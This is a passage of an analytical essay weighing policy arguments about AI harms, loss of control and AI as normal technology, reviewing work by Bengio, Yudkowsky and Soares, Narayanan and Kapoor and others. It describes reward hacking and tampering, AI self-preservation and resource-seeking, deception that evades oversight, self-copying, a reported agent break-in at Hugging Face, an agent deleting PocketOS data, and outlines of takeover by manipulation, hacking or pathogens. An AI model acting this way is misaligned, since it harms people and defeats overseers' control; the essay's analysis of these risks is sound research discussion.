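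Loi and colleagues dispute a calculation used to argue for addressing loss of control first. It follows a common method of comparing risks, which is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its size. If the size includes all the people who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only the present. But the 1% comes from expert opinion, not from repeated trials like the probability that a coin lands heads. In a footnote, they quote critics who say that AI extinction has "no reference class", meaning no set of similar past cases from which to calculate a rate. Richards and colleagues compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

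Probably the best objection comes from Price and Connelly, who argue that critics of the extinction warnings have failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. *Big bang, low bar* develops this point, arguing that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before it deserves serious attention. The absence of past cases is also weak evidence about a new technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear reactor, nobody could have calculated how often reactors melt down, but that ignorance did not make them safe. Even without counting future generations, a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The complaint about near-infinite numbers is a good objection to longtermism, a philosophy that gives the far future overwhelming weight, but it does not apply to this simpler calculation.

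Defenders of the argument can reply that the 1% is still a guess, and that a low threshold also admits many other speculative disasters. Loi and colleagues suggest, for example, that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate and therefore unable to deal with any existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI and say it gets much less attention, though they concede that their suspicion of bias needs research. The reply works against anyone who treats a guessed number as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because an unknown probability isn't necessarily low.

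Richards and colleagues do need the probability to be low, and they rely on the checkpoints to argue that it is. The checkpoints seem more convincing as a case against extinction than against loss of control. A system could escape its operators and do enormous damage long before robots run the mines. The July break-in did not depend on any of the checkpoints. Richards and colleagues do consider an AI that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it, but they propose to counter it with public education and better tools against deception, like those now used against phishing. This is not very reassuring, because fraudsters still take a lot of money despite those measures.

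The other half of the argument, that present harms come with measurable remedies, is also weaker than it sounds, because outsiders could measure many of these harms only if companies released the data. OpenAI, for example, has not published how often ChatGPT still answers suicidal users badly.

#### How much time is left

Some versions of the argument also depend on a forecast of AI progress. In July 2025, Brookings described general intelligence as remote, said larger training runs were producing diminishing returns, and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. It concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve the alignment problem, meaning how to prevent misalignment. That forecast is now out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development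 work the month before, under human supervision. Brookings also considered the alignment problem real and unsolved, and said developers must deal with it before they build generally intelligent systems. With less time available to do so, its case for waiting is weaker.

Lazar and colleagues similarly assumed in 2023 that most signatories of the extinction statement expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They thought the industry leaders among the signatories would shut down their data centres if they really believed it was near. But in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. So some people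 keep working on AI even though they believe the danger could be near. It is fair to ask why, but their continued work is no longer good evidence that they think the danger is far off.

### A review of 81 papers

If the case for existential risk relies on untested assumptions, they should be visible in the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for them in a review of that literature, *AI going rogue?* (2026). On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that used terms such as "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. Reading the abstracts reduced these to 110, and reading the full papers left 81 that met their criteria, such as having existential risk as the main subject.

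At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet. They asked how each paper defined AI, linked AI to existential risk, and dealt with time and probability, and which material and political conditions it discussed.

They found almost nothing on that last question. Few papers mentioned the chips, money, data centres and politics on which any future AI depends, and most assumed that capabilities would keep growing. Many defined dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or sentience, and tended to assume that these would emerge as performance improved, without explaining how. Calculations were common. One paper gave a 5% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general cognitive abilities, would arrive within a few years. Another estimated that a particular kind of AI agent could reduce the probability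 of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look precise. They conclude that policymakers need not treat these futures as a priority.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an assumption can be true even if a paper fails to support it. As the coin experiment illustrates, a system can also learn the wrong goal without being conscious. The criticism is fair when an argument relies on machine sentience, but it doesn't apply to worries about misalignment in the ordinary technical sense.

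The sample also has limits. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases do not cover all views, and suspect that critics of existential risk publish elsewhere. People who take the risk seriously probably do too, since much of this debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. The search terms would also miss a technical paper on reward hacking that never mentioned catastrophe. The review seldom gives the number of papers that share a fault, so "a considerable proportion" could mean 20 papers or 60, although the full list is public and others could count them. The review is reasonable evidence that much of the peer-reviewed writing on existential risk was poorly argued as of 2024, but weak evidence about the risk itself.

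### Responsibility

Every AI system has a developer that trained it, and usually a company that put it to use. A court can order these companies, but not the model, to pay damages. People who say an AI "decided" to do something or "went rogue" are therefore blaming the only party that can't be held to account. People who make this argument conclude that lawmakers should treat AI systems as products and ask who made and sold them.

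In 2023, Gebru and colleagues complained that agency was being misattributed to AI. Brookings states the underlying claim most bluntly: AI models "are tools, not autonomous beings with their own goals and purposes". Yet Bareis and colleagues find that the 81 papers they studied typically present AI as a stand-alone agent and hardly mention the firms that own it.

However, a company can be liable even if its system acted unexpectedly. In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor. Employers often have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even against instructions. A court could similarly find OpenAI liable for the July break-in while accepting that nobody directed the agents to do it.

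Whether this objection succeeds depends on the legal rule. The owner of the tiger is liable however careful they were. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and a company could argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did. Talk of rogue AI might help the company make that argument, so critics have some reason to be wary of such language. But the argument will be hard to make if the company's own senior staff warn in public that AI could kill everyone.

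The tool view could also mislead regulators who take it literally, because they might inspect a system's instructions and never test its behaviour. The Brookings commentary says that AI models will do what developers and deployers tell them to do, but it also describes an agent that developers trained to play a racing game. They rewarded it for points because they wanted it to win, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

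The argument that developers are responsible for what their systems do gives little reason to address one harm before the other. It applies to a chatbot's advice and to an agent's escape, so it supports clear liability rules that cover both.

### Feasibility

A government passes only so many laws a year, and the argument from feasibility is that they should address problems it knows how to solve. Courts and regulators already have laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products. Derek Mobley, for example, is suing Workday under an age discrimination law from 1967. But nobody knows what rule would stop a superintelligence. Richards and colleagues think that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people could be intellectually interesting but yields no "concrete mitigation strategies or regulatory steps".

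Loi and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch's research as an example of work on present harms. AlgorithmWatch tested language models before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. A developer can fix a fault like that, and an outsider can repeat the test. AlgorithmWatch is also developing methods for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights.

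But a problem's importance depends little on how easy it is to solve, and some hard problems need an early start. Loi and colleagues quote a version of this objection from the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". If reliable control of AI takes ten years to develop, a government that waits for a proven remedy before acting will start ten years late.

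The gap in feasibility has also narrowed. Escapes like the one in July call for stronger sandboxes, narrower permissions and better monitoring, which are ordinary engineering. A delay on deletions would have protected PocketOS even from a hostile agent. The existing tools for present harms, however, are often slow or weak. For instance, New York's police had a written warning about facial recognition, but it did not keep Trevis Williams out of jail.

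A reasonable argument for dealing with present harms first is that the practice might build the inspectors, legal powers and habits that a state will need later. A state that can't enforce discrimination law against a hiring program is unlikely to control a frontier developer. Loi and colleagues hope to leave behind institutions "capable of facing whatever future arrives". The argument assumes that the skills transfer, and some would, such as the ability to demand a company's records. But auditing a hiring program teaches an inspector little about containing an agent that can write its own attack code.

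Richards and colleagues go further, arguing that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms but that "the converse is not true". They give the plausible example that limits on publishing AI models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation, but would also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Their second claim is difficult to accept, because they base the whole argument on finite attention, and an official who spends the year on hiring software also has less time for sandboxes. The claim would hold only if fixing present harms also reduced the long-term risk. This seems likely for work on deception and manipulation, which they mention, and less likely for bias in hiring.

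### Power

The argument about power starts from the fact that the companies warning about superintelligence also sell AI and present themselves as the people who can make it safe. Their warnings make their products look powerful, attract investors and get the companies included in government discussions of the danger. The warnings also shift attention from the systems that earn the companies money to systems that do not exist yet. A government that puts superintelligence first therefore lets the industry set the agenda for its own regulation.

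Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences, told Nature in 2023 that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Those letters may not represent the field's views. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence.

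Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about because it doesn't affect near-term profits. Either AI remains controllable and the business continues, or humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. They report that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to policymakers, but not that Heinrich would have acted differently without the adviser.

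Critics repeated the argument after Coxon's warning. Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

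An obvious answer is that the insiders are sincere. Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios reports that Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI, publicly said much the same and added that the most senior employees tend to be the most worried. *Big bang, low bar* makes the more basic objection that we cannot judge whether a claim is true from the motives of the person making it. Dismissing a claim because of those motives is especially risky when it concerns a catastrophe.

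Sincerity doesn't fully answer the critics, since people can profit from a sincere belief and colleagues can talk each other into one. But if motives are grounds for suspicion, that applies to both sides. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the essay on checkpoints, is a vice-president at Google. Meta donates to Brookings, which says donors do not influence its findings.

SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, is also evidence against the claim that existential risk is a comfortable subject for companies. It would have imposed safety testing and legal liability on large developers, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues mention the bill, but they also credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with moving existential risk to the centre of American policy. This seems backwards, as Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of such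 warnings. Much of the industry's influence in Washington has been used to push for faster development of AI and less regulation of every kind of risk. According to the Brookings commentary, governments had already turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025.

The power argument gives good reason to hear from people outside the industry and to check the industry's claims independently. It supports putting present harms first only if attention to extinction displaces attention to other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in survey experiments and found that it does not, as they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

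### Where the camp divides

The people who put present harms first would change their minds for different reasons, and some would hardly change them at all. The Brookings commentary treats existential risk as a real problem for later, so evidence that the risk has become immediate should raise its priority. Richards and colleagues would look for the checkpoints they name, such as governments giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Marcus separates what Coxon could testify to from what Coxon was speculating about, so better evidence could persuade Marcus. Bareis and colleagues are less open, and want attention to shift from possible catastrophes to how companies and states use AI now.

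AlgorithmWatch's position is the least sensitive to new evidence about AI, because its main objection is to the method of comparison. Loi and colleagues hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights, so they reject any calculation in which the risk of a large enough disaster outweighs a wrongful arrest. They accept that future people matter, but they think rights and long-term risk will stay at odds as long as the other side insists on multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives.

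One of the 81 papers suggests that this conflict is avoidable. Bajgar and Horenovsky base long-term AI safety on rights such as life, property and freedom from torture, and their framework covers recommendation software and driverless cars as well as future systems. On that view, losing control of AI would itself be a very large violation of rights. Policymakers who took this approach would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a violation that may never happen.

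## The case for dealing with loss of control first

People who would put loss of control first usually accept that it has not happened yet, but they think governments must act anyway because a severe case might leave nobody able to respond. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI agents might escape control and proposes a different kind of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk, make the case at book length for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

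Yudkowsky and Soares hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Bengio is less certain, and said in an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody, including him, has any guarantee that AI companies' current approaches will fail.

### Five steps

The usual argument has five steps, and each needs something different to be true.

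Losing control of AI would require systems to become much more capable and people to let them act with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues worry about a single system that is good at hacking, persuasion, AI research and long-term planning, rather than one that only predicts protein structures. Planning was still a weak point in early 2025, when the best models matched good programmers only on tasks of a few hours. That has changed quickly, and by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bengio and colleagues also expect autonomy to grow, because companies and countries compete and an agent is more useful if nobody has to watch it. They would be wrong if progress stalled, or if operators kept tight limits on their most capable systems.

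The argument also requires that training leave some of these systems with goals that nobody chose. The coin experiment showed how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect such problems to grow with capability. Suppose developers want A, which is hard to define, so they reward B, which usually goes with it. At first, increasing B also increases A. Beyond some point, the system finds ways to increase B that don't help A or even harm it, and a more capable system finds more of them. This is known as Goodhart's law. In one story, probably untrue, a factory with a quota for the number of nails made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. Models may also pick up unwanted goals by imitation, because they learn from text written by people who lie and who want to stay alive.

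The most extreme case is reward tampering. An agent's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and an agent that understood this could work out that writing a high number there itself would earn more reward than doing its tasks. People would object, so it would first need to make sure they couldn't stop it. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 paper showing that, under certain assumptions, this is the best policy for maximising long-term reward. However, the result concerns an ideal maximiser of reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the trained system need not pursue reward, just as a child who learned table manners through praise may keep them without seeking praise. The argument works only if an unwanted goal persists across many situations and the developers' tests fail to detect it.

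The argument also depends on many different goals leading to the same dangerous behaviour. Whatever a system's task is, it can't finish if someone switches it off, and more money or computing power helps with most tasks. Researchers call staying switched on and gaining resources "instrumental goals", because a system pursues them for the sake of something else. People who can switch the system off are in its way, but while it is weaker than they are, its best course may be to behave well and wait. This reasoning applies best to open-ended goals. An agent whose goal is to fix one bug by Friday gains little from taking over a power station, and would probably be caught if it tried.

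Loss of control also requires oversight to weaken. Researchers can examine a model's behaviour and, partly, its inner workings, but these methods may detect deception but never rule it out. Developers who retrain a system each time they catch it deceiving them may select for deception they can't catch. If AI did most AI research, people would also depend on one generation of systems to build and check the next. Bengio fears that a misaligned model could hide code that helps later versions escape. All this assumes that supervision improves more slowly than the systems do. It may not, since supervisors can use AI too, although they would need some reason to trust it.

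Finally, the loss has to be permanent. A system could copy itself to many computers, so shutting down one would achieve little. Bengio and colleagues doubt that friendly AI systems would be reliable protection, because attacking can be easier than defending. A rogue system could release an engineered virus immediately, whereas a vaccine would need clinical trials and factories even if a friendly system designed it in a day. But to keep running, the rogue system would also have to hold on to its electricity and hardware against determined opposition.

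A chain like this can seem more probable than it is. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. But the same outcome could happen in other ways. Someone could deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a few people would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

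The case for near-certainty is much harder to make. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thought it depended on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### Goals without consciousness

None of these steps requires a system to be conscious or to hate anyone. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an article by Yudkowsky and Soares on the book's website, treats consciousness as a separate topic that the book does not discuss. Bengio and colleagues also leave feelings out of their definition of goals. They call a system goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, other things being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it picks moves that lead to a win, although it presumably feels nothing.

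Some readers suspect that the argument still assumes AI has desires. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, questions the book's suggestion that we can reason about AI as though it had preferences. Whether we can depends on the system. Assuming that a chess program wants to win predicts its moves fairly well, because the program searches for winning moves. A language model's apparent wants can change with its instructions or the character it is imitating, and a takeover would probably require it to keep one aim for a long time. Researchers can at least test how stable a model's aims are, whereas no one can currently test whether it is conscious.

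Bengio and colleagues worry that people, who readily see consciousness in machines, might out of sympathy give them a drive to survive.

### Acting on a low probability

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him, so his case does not depend on disaster being likely. Even a small risk could justify early action, because an irreversible loss of control leaves no chance to correct the mistake and safeguards take a long time to build.

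Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Investigators study a plane crash, engineers change the design, and later planes crash less often. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay. This works only if the people who learn the lesson can still apply it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right".

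Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can learn from weaker systems. But they worry that those lessons might not apply to the first system able to take over, because no system would really have had that option in testing.

Many present harms, such as suicides, are irreversible too. But a government that failed to prevent one death can still change the rules to protect other people, which it could not do after a permanent loss of control. So even if the expected harm from both problems were equal, delaying action on loss of control would be worse.

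A government can't work out from this argument how much to spend. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They cite its use in research on dangerous pathogens and on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Governments that applied the principle without limit would block almost anything, including medical uses of AI that could save lives. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this with an AI that still provides most of the benefits.

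The argument for starting early is easier to accept. Developers need a reliable alignment method before they train a system that could take over. An international agreement to slow down AI development would need inspectors, ways to check what happens inside data centres, and governments that believe the results. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend working on quick, partial safeguards and slower, more ambitious ones at the same time.

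But governments can start work on loss of control early without putting it ahead of present harms. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop his proposal, had raised about $35 million by spring 2026, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. A full-scale version would cost billions. A large government could pay for the early research without taking much money from work on fraud or discrimination, so serious competition for funding would come later.

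### The letter from AI company staff

*Pacing the Frontier* also argues mainly for preparation. Employees of the leading AI companies published the statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

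The AI workers want the option of a pause, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Their request is milder than the 2023 pause letter, and far milder than a 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatories. The Center for AI Safety quotes that statement as calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

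The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The remaining employees may disagree with the letter, or may simply not have wanted to sign it.

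The letter is good evidence that many people with access to unreleased systems are worried, but weaker evidence for a takeover, which it doesn't mention. The Decoder observed that the signatories disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said companies must coordinate to slow down, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to many superintelligences living alongside people.

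Soares thinks the letter is much too soft. He complains that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, and he doubts that security measures could contain a superintelligence that improves itself. Mowshowitz replies that the letter is deliberately vague so that people with different fears can sign it.

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing at full speed whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. An outside authority could solve this by checking that each company kept to an agreement to slow down. Such an arrangement could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws nevertheless urged the companies to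 coordinate among themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's technical proposal is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. He and his colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act to be dangerous in the way they describe. Their design, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

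Scientist AI would learn what is probably true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what a person would probably write next. Developers would start by labelling the training data. Nearly everything people have written would be labelled as a claim with a source, so from a flat-Earth post the system would learn only that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat. Only data such as direct measurements and proved theorems would be labelled as facts. The system would then look for explanations that fit all the data. A good explanation of the flat-Earth posts is that some people hold a false belief.

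*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematical version. The predictor's answer, Q(y | x), should approach P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true given the context x and the data D. During training, an algorithm scores the predictor only on how well it explains the data, and never on what happens after somebody uses an answer, so influencing people does not improve its score.

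Developers could also use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action. Suppose they are 1 to 1,000 if the agent does nothing and 1 to 100 if it goes ahead. The action makes the odds ten times as high, and the guardrail blocks it if the operators have set a lower limit. (The paper uses logarithms of the odds, which turns the ratio into a difference.)

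Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors would do this, and nothing in the training favours them. The assumptions concern how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, and experiments have not yet tested them properly. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the data but does not supply a finished method. The proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents built on the predictor need separate solutions.

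Those larger agents are the main practical difficulty, because companies and their customers want AI that can do a worker's job, and a predictor mainly gives advice. A user could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues conceded this in 2025 and said that preventing it would take laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards.

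Bengio now wants to build the agent himself. He told 80,000 Hours that developers could construct one from the predictor and keep the same guarantees. But a clever agent searching for plans that its guardrail will approve may find one that the guardrail approves by mistake. Part of Bengio's answer is that the predictor would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and would reject questions on which it was unreliable. That might work, but the published proof does not cover it, and a guardrail that rejects everything unfamiliar could make the agent much less useful. Critics whom Wiblin mentions also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

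Even a perfect design would not stop somebody from removing the guardrail on purpose. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent unintended loss of control. He wants action on both, but his present view gives less support than his 2025 paper did to ranking accidental loss of control above every other danger.

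### Is human weakness the real problem?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct popular objections to worrying about extinction and test each premise. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so they are not entirely neutral.

According to one objection, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or a willingness to believe hype. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them. So governments have little need to spend much on takeover scenarios.

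The conclusion doesn't follow, because somebody may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which human failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that every route to disaster involves a failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender of the objection could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but by that standard every accident with any technology is a human failing, and the objection no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Some failings, such as experts' misjudgments, may also be impossible to fix. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most prominent AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

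The objection does describe some real cases well. At PocketOS, a person had left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and correcting that kind of mistake is far easier than working out how to control an AI's goals. It therefore makes sense for a company to fix ordinary carelessness first, but that is a poor reason for a government to ignore what might go wrong afterwards.

### Will there be chances to intervene?

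Richards and colleagues argue that people would pass several visible checkpoints before AI could cause extinction, and could stop at any of them. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the decision about whether to build a superintelligence from the opportunities that would remain afterwards.

Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the later opportunities. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage. Much of this follows from their definition, though, which makes a superintelligence far better than people at virtually everything, including planning and persuasion. They say less about systems that are very capable but still have serious weaknesses, which will presumably come first.

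Recognising a dangerous AI system in advance is difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly in larger models. Agreeing not to build one is also difficult. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. To follow the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice, which was simply not to build a "Doomsday Computer", people would have to do both.

The events of July 2026 partly support each side. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved. Within days, more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down. So people noticed the warning, but they have not shown that they can agree on a response.

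Bengio and colleagues expect AI's dangerous abilities to rise steadily, perhaps with no single moment when it becomes generally intelligent. This supports the objection more than their case, since a gradual rise should bring more warnings. The warnings would be less useful if capable systems learned to hide their intentions, or if automated research left only months to respond.

### A takeover without a mechanism?

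Critics also complain that nobody explains how AI would take control. Bengio and colleagues reply that trying to predict the details is futile, just as a player who faces the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. They do offer a rough outline, in which a system acquires resources and skills, gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and then disempowers humanity, perhaps with an engineered pathogen. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of their book to a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer.

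The chess comparison is less helpful than it looks. We know that a chess program will beat a person because programs have done so many times, under fixed rules and from an equal position. Even the best program loses if it starts with too few pieces, and an AI would start without factories, an army or legal rights. If no particular account of a takeover needs to be plausible, it is also hard to say what evidence would count against the general claim.

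But it is wrong to say that there is no mechanism at all. Software can already break into computers and move money, and people do physical work for employers they never meet. Bengio and colleagues accept that, until robots improve, a rogue AI would rely on human industry for energy and hardware. They suggest that it could get what it needed by influencing a few powerful people, such as a dictator whose subordinates follow orders. That is a plausible outline of how people could lose control while the economy kept running. Extinction is harder to explain without the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues describe.

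## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, starts from how people adopt a new technology, while arguments about losing control usually start from how capable AI will become. Narayanan had earlier co-written one of the replies to the 2023 extinction statement.

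Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Both reject the picture of AI as a separate species that determines its own future. They describe AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people can and should keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A reader could accept that AI is a tool today and still doubt that it will remain one.

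"AI as Normal Technology" describes what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. This makes it hard to use the essay to answer someone like Yoshua Bengio, who worries about outcomes far from the median.

### Why they expect it to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention (developing AI methods), innovation (making products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms in general use the tool.

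New technologies spread slowly because organisations have to change to benefit from them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more delay where errors are dangerous. Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of prediction in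 decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

If benefits and harms arise mainly when people put AI to use, then companies, regulators and users have years to influence both, however fast the models improve. Most of the essay's policy advice depends on this deployment argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them.

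### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think the important thing is power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge.

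On this view, loss of control requires capable systems first to gain power and then to act against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first by limiting what a system can do.

They also think that AI will rarely be far ahead of people who use AI themselves. That seems right as long as the people can keep up and their own AI is trustworthy. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they consider chess unusual because few real tasks depend on such fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic tools and keep people in charge of the whole system.

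"AI as Normal Technology" recommends methods of control that fall between trusting a model's values and having a person approve every action. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold, as stock exchanges do with trading. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

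The PocketOS deletion supports much of this, since either least privilege or reversible actions would have contained the damage. But both remedies were well known, and nobody had applied them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to lead companies to adopt such controls, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

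They therefore argue that developers and deployers should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps the market leaves.

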